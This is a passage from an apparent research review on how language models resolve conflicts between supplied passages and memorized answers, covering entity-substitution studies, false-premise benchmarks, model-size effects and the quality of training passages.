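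The filter may also contribute to the contrast. Given the correct passage, the reader answers 62.7% of the overlap questions correctly but only 32.9% of the others. Questions without overlap may simply be harder, since their answers tend to be rarer, but the reader probably also answers some overlap questions from memory. Those questions can pass the filter even if the reader doesn't use the passage, while a question without overlap passes mainly if the reader finds the answer there. A low ratio is therefore to be expected on the questions without overlap that remain.

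NewsQA has a higher ratio than the development questions without overlap, although it comes from a different source. Longpre and colleagues removed NewsQA examples that also appeared in the reader's training set, but the remaining examples can still have answers that appeared there. News stories and Google queries share many answers, such as countries and politicians, which may explain the difference.

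In a retrieval system, the reader model is most likely to ignore a new document when it was trained on the question and the answer has since changed, which is when the document is most needed. An evaluation on questions absent from the training data would miss most of this problem.

### Extractive readers, aliases and confidence

The extractive reader, which can only copy words from the passage, had a negligible memorization ratio in the same experiment. But its answer was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% on NewsQA. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty when the passage conflicts with what the model learned. Another possible explanation is that the edits damaged some passages, since human graders also missed some of the substitutes.

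Alias substitution creates no conflict but still disturbs the T5 reader. Other answers make up roughly 9% of its outputs, even after excluding near-matches to the original answer. The reader also gave the original name more often than it did under corpus substitution. It may have done so without ignoring the passage, for example by linking "Simon Peter" in the text to the more usual "Saint Peter". Longpre and colleagues suggest that the model may detect a conflict even where there is none.

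The reader's confidence also tends to fall when the passage contradicts its memorized answer. On the training questions and the development questions with answer overlap, confidence fell after the substitution in about 74% of cases, compared with the around 50% expected if the substitution made no difference. The 74% figure doesn't measure how far confidence fell.

However, low confidence is a poor reason to decline to answer where memorized answers are common. On the training questions, confidence fell less often when the reader gave the original answer than when it gave the substitute, so a rule based on falling confidence would reject correct readings slightly more often than memorized answers. The rule would do better on the development questions without overlap, where confidence fell for 66.7% of original answers and 52.0% of substitutes, and on NewsQA, where the figures were 75.7% and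 60.8%, but these two sets contain far fewer memorized answers to catch. A system in use also has only one version of the passage, so it cannot compare its confidence before and after an edit and would need a fixed threshold.

These results all come from 2021 models. The reader models had at most 11 billion parameters and were trained on one set of questions. A current chat model has usually not been trained this way on the test questions. It has also learned its facts from much more text, and it can follow an instruction to use only the passage.

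### Recent models and a single false sentence

Tests of newer models give very different figures, depending on what the supplied text claims and what the model has to do with it. The recent test closest to an entity substitution uses one false sentence instead of a passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions from PopQA, first closed-book and then after a sentence that gave a wrong answer of the same kind as the right one. For example, the models were told that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, which was actually directed by Gus Trikonis, and then asked who directed it.

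Two variations test whether the models keep their own answers. In the first, the model's closed-book answer appears as its previous turn in the conversation, and the user then says that a new source disagrees and gives the false sentence. In the second, run on 100 of the questions, the model is told to rely on its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. The last three columns give the share of replies that adopted the false answer.

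| Model | Correct closed-book | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When given the sentence alone, four of the five models gave the false answer at least 96% of the time, so memorized and other answers together made up 4% or less. The T5 reader's rate of giving the substitute was rarely above half. Llama 4 Maverick resisted the false answer most often, in 60 of the 450 cases by Jeripity Venkata's count. Some of those sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

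A weakness of this test is that the models got between 38% and 60% of the questions wrong without help, as the closed-book column shows. A model that adopts a false answer to one of those questions has not overridden a correct memory. But this does not explain the high rates of the three proprietary models. In a further variation, where the user's message reminded the model of its earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata compared the questions each model had answered correctly without help with those it had not. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time for the first group and 98.3% for the second. The figures were 93.2% and 95.4% for Claude, and 96.2% and 97.9% for Gemini. Only Llama's rates differed significantly, at 56.6% and 83.0%.

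The rate of false answers also drops for more than one reason after a model has given its own answer. DeepSeek V3's rate fell by more than 40 points, but it kept its earlier answer in only about 21% of those cases. In another 25.5%, its reply matched neither answer, often because it hedged or declined to choose.

This task is much easier than the T5 reader's, which was to find the substitute in a full passage. The false sentence almost repeats the wording of the question, contains no other candidate answer, and has no surrounding details that still fit the original answer. Some of the improvement since 2021 may therefore come from the easier test rather than better models. The study scored replies by string matching, which could also credit a reply that mentions the false answer in order to correct it. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its comparison with earlier work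 gives 47% as the rate at which the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the document, but their paper reports no such rate.

### Passages that contradict common knowledge

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with longer passages, produced a much less favourable result. It tested 18 chat models released up to September 2024. Its counterfactual part uses about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the passage.

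Without a passage, nearly half of the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 96.3%. With the false passage, the correct reply is the false option, and GPT-4o chose it 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the same task, so the passages were clear enough. Sampling answers with some randomness, instead of always taking the most probable words, improved the scores only slightly.

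This test differs from an entity substitution in several ways. The passage is coherent and written from scratch, so leftover details from an original text cannot explain the failures. The options include the memorized answer. The score records only whether the reply contains the false option that the passage supports, so GPT-4o's remaining 52.5% may include some replies that chose a different wrong option rather than the true one. The passage also contradicts a general fact about the world, not just a name. Much else that a model has learned depends on wood not being magnetic, whereas few other facts depend on who directed a particular film.

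Another part of FaithEval suggests that the kind of fact matters a lot. Ming and colleagues also took questions from ten existing datasets, including Natural Questions, NewsQA and TriviaQA, and had a language model alter each passage so that it supported a different answer. They kept about 1,500 examples that at least two of three crowdworkers judged valid. They mainly wanted to see whether a model shown both passages would notice the conflict, but they also tested each passage alone. Most models did about as well with the altered passage as with the original. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored higher with the altered passages (88%) than with the originals (81%).

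These altered passages are much closer to corpus substitutions than the science passages are, and models showed little sign of relying on memorized answers when reading them. But the questions also covered facts the models may not have known. Many NewsQA answers are details of one news story, and a model that never learned them has no memorized answer to give. The questions also had no answer options. The large gap between the two parts of FaithEval could therefore come from the type of fact, the strength of the memory or the question format.

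### GPT-5.2 and the instruction to use only the passage

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified each model's memorized answer more carefully. They used questions with at least two documented answers and counted an answer as memorized only if the model chose it under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its memorized answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. For instance, if the memorized answer was that debris from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages by editing the one that agreed with the memorized answer.

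In the task most similar to an entity-substitution test, the models had to ignore their own beliefs and choose which of four answers the passage supported. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the main comparison, had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs. Contradiction made little difference when the models only had to copy the sentence that contained the answer, so they could find the relevant words but were less likely to choose them as the answer.

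GPT-5.2 also made errors when given the opposite instruction, to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. A single memorization rate would hide that the model sometimes rejects passages it should follow and often follows passages it should reject.

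As in FaithEval, part of the drop may come from the content of the passages. One example recommends treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and there is good reason for a chat model not to endorse that, even in a reading test. The task also sometimes requires paraphrase or inference, and the accuracy score does not show whether a wrong choice matched the model's memorized answer.

Sun and colleagues also found that a model's memory can affect how it grades answers. They had planned to use GPT-4o to grade free-text answers, and compared its grades with human ones on 50 examples. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person and 0.90 between two people. In the toothache example, the tested model repeated the passage's advice, as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.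 Because such a grader could count a faithful answer as a failure to follow the passage, the main experiments used multiple choice.

### Combining a false premise with stored knowledge

Some newer benchmarks return to replacing entities but ask questions that need more than one fact. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced ConFiQA, whose passages start from a chain of facts, each linking one entity to another. A language model first writes a true passage, and a program then replaces one or more entities, because a model asked to write a false passage directly may ignore or contradict the false fact. The multi-step questions require a model to carry the replacement through to the end of the chain. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reuses these questions in a benchmark that pairs each passage with a near-copy lacking the key information. Researchers can use the pairs to check whether a model's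 answer depends on the evidence in the passage or merely agrees with it.

ConFiQA supplies the altered facts in a passage. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) supplies only one step of the reasoning, and the model has to remember the other. The paper tests GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, on yes-or-no questions about causes. In one example, the model has to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand and say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The model is expected to take the first step from the premise and the second from what it knows about deserts.

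When the premise agreed with the models' knowledge, they scored between 90% and 100%. When it contradicted their knowledge, scores fell to near 50%, the level expected from guessing. Neither asking GPT-4o to reason step by step nor training it further on 160 worked examples solved the problem. The training did raise its accuracy to about 90% when the premise only added new information.

This is weaker evidence of reliance on memory than it may seem. In an entity substitution, a model can copy the answer from the passage. Here the premise contains neither "yes" nor "no", and a model can treat the premise as true but still fail to connect it with the second step. Premises that only added information, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, already reduced the scores of models without the extra training to between 60% and 75%. So at least part of the drop comes from combining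 the two steps rather than from contradiction, although Yamin and colleagues point out that models may also be weakly biased towards the answer that rain does not change a child's diet. Some of the intended answers are also disputable, since someone could accept that rain expands deserts and still doubt that it helps cacti.

Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, to study the difficulty without the influence of a chat model's later training. After further training on questions with a false premise, these models made the opposite mistake: they quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, and never became good at ignoring a premise that was irrelevant to the question. When training included such questions from the beginning, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type.

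## Do larger models rely more on memory?

Larger models relied more on memory in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, who trained T5 readers with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on Natural Questions and tested them on corpus substitutions. On the training questions, and on development questions with answer overlap, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest reader to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. It even rose for the 11-billion-parameter reader on questions without answer overlap, where memorized answers were otherwise rare. Much larger language models already existed, so the result suggested that the problem would get worse.

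But the ratio also rises when a reader has memorized more answers. All four readers trained on the same questions, but a larger network usually retains more of its training data, and Longpre and colleagues did not ask the questions without passages to measure how much each reader had retained. Their experiment shows that larger readers give more memorized answers, but not that a larger reader that has memorized an answer is more likely to give it instead of the passage's answer.

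### Testing only what every model knows

In 2022, Li and colleagues removed part of this ambiguity by comparing five models only on questions that all five had answered correctly in a closed-book test. The models were T5 with 3 billion parameters, the largest T5 (13 billion by their count), and Google's PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They left out the smaller T5 models, which responded poorly to the closed-book prompts. Those prompts included example questions answered with "I don't know" or a question mark, to encourage models to abstain instead of guessing.

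*Controllability* is the share of these questions on which a model gives the answer in a relevant altered passage. A reply counts if it contains more than 80% of the words in the substitute answer, ignoring common words such as "the". Controllability fell as models grew, both before and after several kinds of fine-tuning on question answering. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose with size, so weaker reading probably doesn't explain the drop. After standard fine-tuning, the largest T5 followed 37% of the altered passages and PaLM 62B followed 15%, although the two models also differ in architecture.

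This selection prevents small models from appearing to follow the altered passage only because they never learned the original answer. It also excludes cases where a model's closed-book answer happens to match the invented substitute, which would make weaker models look more controllable.

The selection does not equalize how strongly the models have memorized the facts. The weakest model determines which questions remain, so these mostly concern facts that appear very often in training text. A model with 540 billion parameters has probably memorized them much more strongly than one with 3 billion. Controllability also counts only substitute answers, so part of the decline could come from answers that are neither the substitute nor the memorized one.

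### Thirty-one models and one false statement

The most extensive test of the effect of model size came in September 2026, when Fouilhé and colleagues repeated and extended a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. The 2023 study tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on world capitals. Its results suggested that larger models gave memorized answers more often, though Yu and colleagues did not say so explicitly.

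The new study covers 31 models from four families: seven Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion), eleven Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion) and nine Ministral-3 models (3 to 14 billion). For Qwen3 and Ministral-3, it includes both base models and post-trained versions, which are trained further to work as assistants or reasoning models.

Each prompt contains one false statement followed by a question about the same fact. For the capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of all the others, leaving out any that were also correct, for 47,299 prompts. They took five more relations from the existing ParaConflict dataset. Every model received the same plain text and could write up to ten tokens, which the experimenters searched for the true and the false answer. This keeps the comparison uniform, but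 it prevents the reasoning models from working through the problem first, as they normally would.

The table gives the average share of memorized answers across the 31 models and the rank correlation between each model's share and its size. The correlation is 1 if every larger model gives more memorized answers than every smaller one, and 0 if the ordering by size is unrelated to the ordering by share.

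| Relation | Prompts | Memorized answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| All relations | | 24% | 0.53 |

All these correlations are statistically significant, but the significance tests treat the 31 models as independent cases, and several are versions of the same model. Size is also confounded with the amount of training data. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 120 times as many, so a comparison that pools the families partly compares amounts of training data.

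Within model families, the trend is much less regular. The next table lists results from the smallest model to the largest. The figures for capitals are averages of the study's results for ten equal groups of countries. The last column shows how often a model adopted the false statement across all six relations.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Memorized capital (%) | False answer adopted, all relations (%) |
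|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.16, 0.41, 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 10, 15, 39, 64, 34, 44 | 71, 86, 76, 85, 76, 70, 81 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12, 0.36, 0.77, 1.5 | 5, 7, 13, 31 | 90, 94, 88, 93 |
| Qwen3, base | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 14, 13, 21, 23, 28 | 89, 77, 61, 39, 40 |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 3, 4, 12, 29, 1, 12 | 76, 80, 64, 71, 49, 48 |
| Ministral-3, base | 3, 8, 14 | 30, 43, 67 | 79, 76, 73 |

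Base Qwen3 fits the expected pattern best. Its average correlation between size and memorized answers is 0.85 across the six relations, and larger models adopt the false statement less often. Pythia's average is 0.50, but on company headquarters its larger models give fewer memorized answers (−0.56). On capitals, Pythia's memorized answers peak at 2.8 billion parameters and then drop. Ministral-3 has only three sizes, so its separate correlations mean little: a rank correlation without ties must be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

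The last column also shows that a model can give more memorized answers without giving fewer answers from the context. Pythia 12B follows the false statement more often than Pythia 160M (81% against 71%), and it also gives the memorized capital far more often. Pythia 160M must therefore give many answers that match neither the statement nor the truth. Larger models can give memorized answers in place of some of these.

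Model size is also a poor guide to how much models from different families rely on memory. Among 14-billion-parameter models, base Ministral-3 gives the memorized capital 67% of the time, base Qwen3 28%, and post-trained Qwen3 1%. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, gives the memorized capital more often than Qwen3 32B. These rates also depend on the prompt. Changing only the question's wording raises the rate for post-trained Qwen3 14B from 0% to 95%.

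### Do larger models simply know more?

Fouilhé and colleagues also measured what each model could recall when the prompt contained no false statement, using 2,146 unfinished sentences that covered all six relations. Recall rose steadily with size, from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, and from 28% to 64% for base Qwen3. Base Ministral-3 reached 78%.

Many of the low memorization rates among small models occur because those models never learned the facts. None of the GPT-2 models, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, could name a single book's author. Part of the high correlation between model size and memorization rate for book authors (0.81) therefore reflects larger models learning facts that smaller ones did not.

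Capitals and official languages allow a fairer comparison because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recall 85% or more of these facts. When one of these models answers "London" for Poland, it has usually followed the passage even though it can recall the correct answer. Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as a genuine competition between memory and context. These two relations also have the weakest correlations, 0.48 and 0.43, compared with 0.77 or more for the other four. This would be expected if much of the effect of size came from knowledge, although the study does not test the difference directly.

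Even so, better recall doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Base Ministral-3 gives the memorized capital 30% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 67% at 14 billion, and base Qwen3 goes from 13% at 1.7 billion to 28% at 14 billion. All these models can recall most capitals, so their recall cannot have risen by enough to account for the change. Pythia's rate rises and falls over a similar range of sizes. So even among models that can recall the facts, size, or something that changes with it, sometimes makes them answer from memory more often.

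### Separating size from knowledge

One way to separate the two is to compare each model's score on the questions it can answer unaided with its score on the full set. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with entity substitutions on Natural Questions, following the method of Longpre and colleagues. It tested four InstructGPT models from OpenAI, with 0.3, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

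On the full set, the memorization ratio rose with model size, but on the questions each model knew, it generally fell. The largest model gave the original answer to 32.1% of the questions it knew and the substitute to 59.0%, a memorization ratio of 35.2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at giving up a remembered answer, but still give more memorized answers overall because they remember so many more. From smallest to largest, the models knew the answers to 121, 132, 756 and 2,773 test examples. The largest knew about 23 times as many answers as the smallest, so it would have had to repeat known answers at about 1/23 of the smallest model's rate to give the same number of memorized answers.

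The result on the full set may matter more to someone choosing a model to answer from documents, because that set includes every case in which the model can answer from memory instead. The result on known questions is the relevant one for whether larger models are more likely to keep a memorized answer when the passage contradicts it, and it contradicts what Li and colleagues found on their known questions.

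The studies may disagree because they chose their questions differently. Li and colleagues gave every model the same well-known facts, which the largest models had probably memorized most strongly, so their design could make large models look more reliant on memory than they are. Zhou and colleagues gave each model its own set of questions that it could answer from memory. The smallest model's 121 examples are likely to be very familiar facts, whereas the largest model's 2,773 must include many obscure ones that it may have memorized only weakly, which could make it look less reliant on memory. The sets for the two smallest models are also so small that any percentage of answers is uncertain by up to about nine points. OpenAI released the 175-billion-parameter model as version 003 and the others as version 001, so the models may differ in training as well as size.

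A fair comparison would therefore also match how strongly each model remembers the fact. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, provide a way to measure this. They ask a question in seven different wordings without a passage, group the replies that agree, and calculate

*S*(*Q*) = Σᵢ (*N*ᵢ / *n*) · log(*N*ᵢ / *n*),

where *N*ᵢ is the number of replies in group *i* and *n* is 7. The score is 0 if all seven replies agree and becomes more negative as they scatter. With natural logarithms, six matching replies and one different one give about −0.41, and seven different replies give −1.95. For example, when asked who sings the Christmas song "Mary Did You Know", Llama 2 7B named Mark Lowry for some wordings but Brandy Clark for another, so its memory of the singer is not fully consistent.

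They then showed each model a sentence contradicting its answer and had it choose between the remembered answer, the contradicting one and "Uncertain". On both datasets, all six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, chose the memorized answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4 did so on almost half of the Natural Questions items, where its memory was strong. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that testing every model on the same dataset favours models that know less. A weakness of their score is that a model can repeat the same guess seven times without having learned anything.

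The cleanest test would be to teach invented facts to models of several sizes until all of them recalled each fact equally consistently, and then give them passages that contradict those facts. Any remaining difference between sizes could not come from larger models having learned more facts or having seen them more often. A simpler test would compare versions of one model saved at different points in training, to see how far growing knowledge changes its answers when size stays fixed. None of the studies above ran either test.

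### Results that go against the trend

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect of size among models from a single family. The benchmark includes Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. One dataset uses entity substitutions on Natural Questions. A second, CounterFact, contradicts a single fact in one sentence, for instance by changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to France. The third, DRUID, asks whether real evidence from the web supports a claim.

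Hagström and colleagues report correlations between model size and following the contradicting text of 0.09 on Natural Questions, −0.01 on CounterFact and −0.08 on DRUID. These are not directly comparable with the correlations from Fouilhé and colleagues, who averaged each model's answers first. Hagström and colleagues score each example as 0 or 1, and if they correlate those individual scores with size, random variation between examples brings the coefficients closer to zero even when there is a real trend.

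Memory strength had a much larger effect on CounterFact, with a correlation of −0.44. Hagström and colleagues measured it as the probability a model gives its most likely answer without any context. But on Natural Questions the correlation was 0.09, so a strong memory did not make models less likely to follow the substituted passages. Memory strength may matter most when the only evidence against the memorized answer is a single bare sentence.

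Across the eleven models Hagström and colleagues tested, which also include GPT-4.1 and Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A, larger models generally used the supplied text better on Natural Questions and DRUID but worse on CounterFact. These scores also cover supporting and irrelevant texts, so they do not measure conflicts alone. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the short CounterFact statements contain too little information to overcome the firmer knowledge of larger models. Larger models are also better at finding and understanding the answer in a full passage, which could offset their stronger memory. But passage length cannot fully explain the results, because Li and colleagues also used full passages and found that larger models followed them less.

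Scores on FaithEval, a benchmark of false science passages, mostly suggest that larger models rely more on memory. In the results listed in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), Llama 3.1 chose the answer supported by the false passage 68.5% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 55.2% with 70 billion. Phi-3 fell from 75.7% in its mini version to 60.8% in its medium version. But Gemma 2 scored 55.7% at both 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Cohere's Command R+ scored higher than the smaller Command R (73.6% against 69.3%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading proprietary model when the benchmark appeared, scored 73.9%, so strong models can do well on this test. The paper suggests that larger models may rely more on what they know. The scores cannot show whether those models are less likely to follow a passage that contradicts what they know or just know more of the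 science.

A model can recognize a false statement and still reproduce it faithfully. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of them false. Larger models were better at telling which inputs were true, yet false inputs lowered the ratings of the texts by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. With a second language model as judge, the effect was three to four times as large, which would be at most about 0.2 points. This is a milder test than entity substitution, partly because models are less likely to know local facts and because the task is to put the input into words instead of answering a question about it.

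The 2021 trend also gives little basis for predicting how the newest models will behave. Proprietary models nearly always adopted a false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the test was much easier and the companies do not publish the models' sizes, so the result does not show how size affects reliance on memory. The largest model in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues has 32 billion parameters, so the study's correlations do not show what happens in much larger models.

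## How does the quality of the training passages change reliance on memory?

A reader learns during training how useful passages are. Each training example pairs a question with a retrieved passage, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable. If the correct answer is "Germany" and the passage contains it, the reader can improve by learning to find it there. If the passage doesn't contain it, the reader can improve only by storing the answer in its weights. A reader that often trains on passages without the answer therefore memorizes more answers and also learns to rely less on passages. Both changes raise the memorization ratio.

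The same thing can happen to part of a training set. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on questions about two IBM manuals that appeared after the model's training data ended. If every training question about a chapter comes with irrelevant passages, the model has to memorize that chapter, and may then ignore a relevant passage when given one. If the questions always come with the right passage, the model may never memorize the chapter. Bhushan and colleagues call this conditional memorization bias and report that their experiments confirm it. To counter it, they train on each question both with and without a useful passage.

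### Training on lower-ranked passages

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of passage quality by deliberately making retrieval worse. They trained additional T5 readers on the *k*-th ranked passage for each question instead of the top-ranked one, using dense passage retrieval for some readers and TF-IDF for others. They measured the quality of each set of training passages by its answer recall, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the correct answer.

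With both retrievers, the memorization ratio on the Natural Questions development set rose as answer recall fell. Training on passages known to contain the answer nearly eliminated memorized answers. The readers were all tested on the same kind of passage, so the difference must come mainly from their training, although the filter may contribute a little.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise comes from better memory and how much from a weaker tendency to follow the passage. Testing the models without passages would have helped separate the two. Training on correct passages isn't an easy remedy, because someone has to mark one for every question, and the leading systems of the time trained on whatever their retrievers found. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed adding altered passages to the training data.

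### From one training passage to a hundred

Chen and colleagues objected that training with a single passage per question is unrealistic, because most systems gave their readers many passages to make up for failed searches. On Natural Questions, the top-ranked passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time, and at least one of the top 100 contained it 88.7% of the time. If retrieval worked about as well on the training questions, a reader given one passage had to answer from memory in about half of its training examples, compared with about one in nine for a reader given 100.

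They trained Fusion-in-Decoder readers on different numbers of passages, then replaced the answer in every test passage that mentioned it. The table gives each reader's memorization ratio with one passage at test time and with as many as it had in training.

| Training passages | Natural Questions: answer recall | Ratio, one test passage | Ratio, same number | TriviaQA: answer recall | Ratio, one test passage | Ratio, same number |
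|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 85.7% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 87.2% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 13.3% | 8.5% |

When readers get the same number of passages in training and at test time, the ratio falls as that number rises, from 14.1% to 3.6% on Natural Questions and from 34.8% to 8.5% on TriviaQA. Most of the drop comes from training, since the ratio still falls to 1.5% on Natural Questions and 13.3% on TriviaQA when every reader gets a single test passage. Giving a reader more passages at test time changes its ratio by about two points or less, usually upwards, except for the TriviaQA reader trained on 100 passages, whose ratio falls by nearly five points.

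Most of the improvement comes with the first few passages, when answer recall also rises fastest. On Natural Questions, however, the ratio rises slightly between 50 and 100 passages. This may be because Chen and colleagues trained the smaller readers themselves but took the 100-passage reader ready-made from the developers of Fusion-in-Decoder, who had used the reader to improve the retriever.

These ratios cover only the minority of questions that pass the filter, and that subset differs in every row. The number of passages can't explain all of the difference from Longpre and colleagues' results, since their ratio with one training passage was about twice the 14.1% here. Longpre and colleagues used the version of Natural Questions from the reading competition, while Chen and colleagues used an open-retrieval version, in which the system searches all of Wikipedia in 100-word pieces.

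The test passages also differ, because Chen and colleagues used whatever the retriever found. If a passage lacked the answer and the reader gave it anyway, there was nothing in the passage to replace, and the reader would presumably give the same answer again. Any such question that stayed in the test would count as a memorized answer even though the passage didn't contradict it. This would affect the one-passage reader most, since it most often had to answer without help from the passage during training.

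### Does the effect carry over to other questions?

Chen and colleagues also tested each reader on the dataset it wasn't trained on, to see whether it followed altered passages only on the kind of question it had trained on. For readers trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 22.9% with one passage to 8.6% with 100. For readers trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, it fell from 20.0% to 5.6%. Training on better passages therefore seems to change how a reader treats passages in general, as well as which answers it has stored.

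Answer recall doesn't fully explain these results. TriviaQA readers had higher answer recall than Natural Questions readers when both trained on one passage, yet their ratio was more than twice as high. The test questions account for part of the difference, since with 100 passages the ratio on TriviaQA is almost the same whichever dataset the reader trained on (8.6% and 8.5%).

The remaining reliance on memory comes mostly from training on question answering. When all 100 passages contradicted the original answer, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% for questions with answer overlap and 0.5% for those without. On TriviaQA, the ratios were 9.4% and 2.8%. Longpre and colleagues found a similar split with a single passage.

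Chen and colleagues also warn that memorized answers may not stay this rare in models that store much more knowledge than their 770-million-parameter reader.

### More passages or better ones?

Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) point out in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* that adding passages from further down a ranking changes both their number and their quality. They define quality as the share of passages that support the answer. By that definition, the hundred passages that Chen and colleagues used were probably worse than the single one. On Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 out of 100 mentioned the answer, while the top-ranked passage contained it nearly half the time. The memorization ratio fell anyway, so it probably depends on whether the answer appears somewhere in the passages, even if most of them are useless.

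Akimoto and colleagues varied the number and quality of training passages separately and measured accuracy on unaltered passages. Quality affected accuracy more than number did, and readers did best when the mix of relevant and irrelevant passages at test time resembled the mix in their training. In one comparison on Natural Questions, every reader trained on ten passages per question. When only one of the ten test passages was relevant, a reader trained with one relevant passage per question scored 69.8%, while a reader trained with three scored 53.9%. When three test passages were relevant, the first reader scored 88.6% and the second scored 93.0%.

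Akimoto and colleagues found that training on mostly irrelevant passages made a reader more selective. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the input as it writes its answer. With three relevant passages out of ten at test time, the reader trained with one relevant passage per question gave the relevant ones 56% of its attention in the ninth of its twelve layers, compared with 47% for the reader trained with three. Every training question had at least one relevant passage, so the readers never needed to recall an answer. The experiment did not measure memorization, but its results fit the explanation that irrelevant passages teach a reader to search harder if another passage has the answer and to rely on memory if none does.

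### Two readers that combine passages differently

How a reader combines its passages matters as well. Chen and colleagues compared Fusion-in-Decoder with a model called RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, a name that now covers retrieval-based systems in general. Instead of writing one answer from all its passages together, RAG works out the probability of an answer *a* from each passage *c*ᵢ separately and then takes a weighted sum,

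*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σᵢ *p*(*c*ᵢ | *q*) · *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*ᵢ),

where *p*(*c*ᵢ | *q*) is the weight the retriever gives the passage.

With five passages in training and at test time, RAG had a memorization ratio of 15.3% and Fusion-in-Decoder 4.8%. RAG's lower answer recall (62.5%, against 72.9%) should explain some of this gap. But the Fusion-in-Decoder reader trained with a single passage had a ratio of 14.1%, still below RAG's, with an answer recall of only 48.5%, so RAG's design probably contributes too. In RAG's formula, a passage without the answer can add to the sum only if the reader recalls the answer from memory, so training may favor memorization even when another passage contains the answer. Fusion-in-Decoder can copy the answer from whichever passage has it. RAG also trains its retriever and reader together, so the gap can't be attributed with confidence to how the two models combine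 passages.

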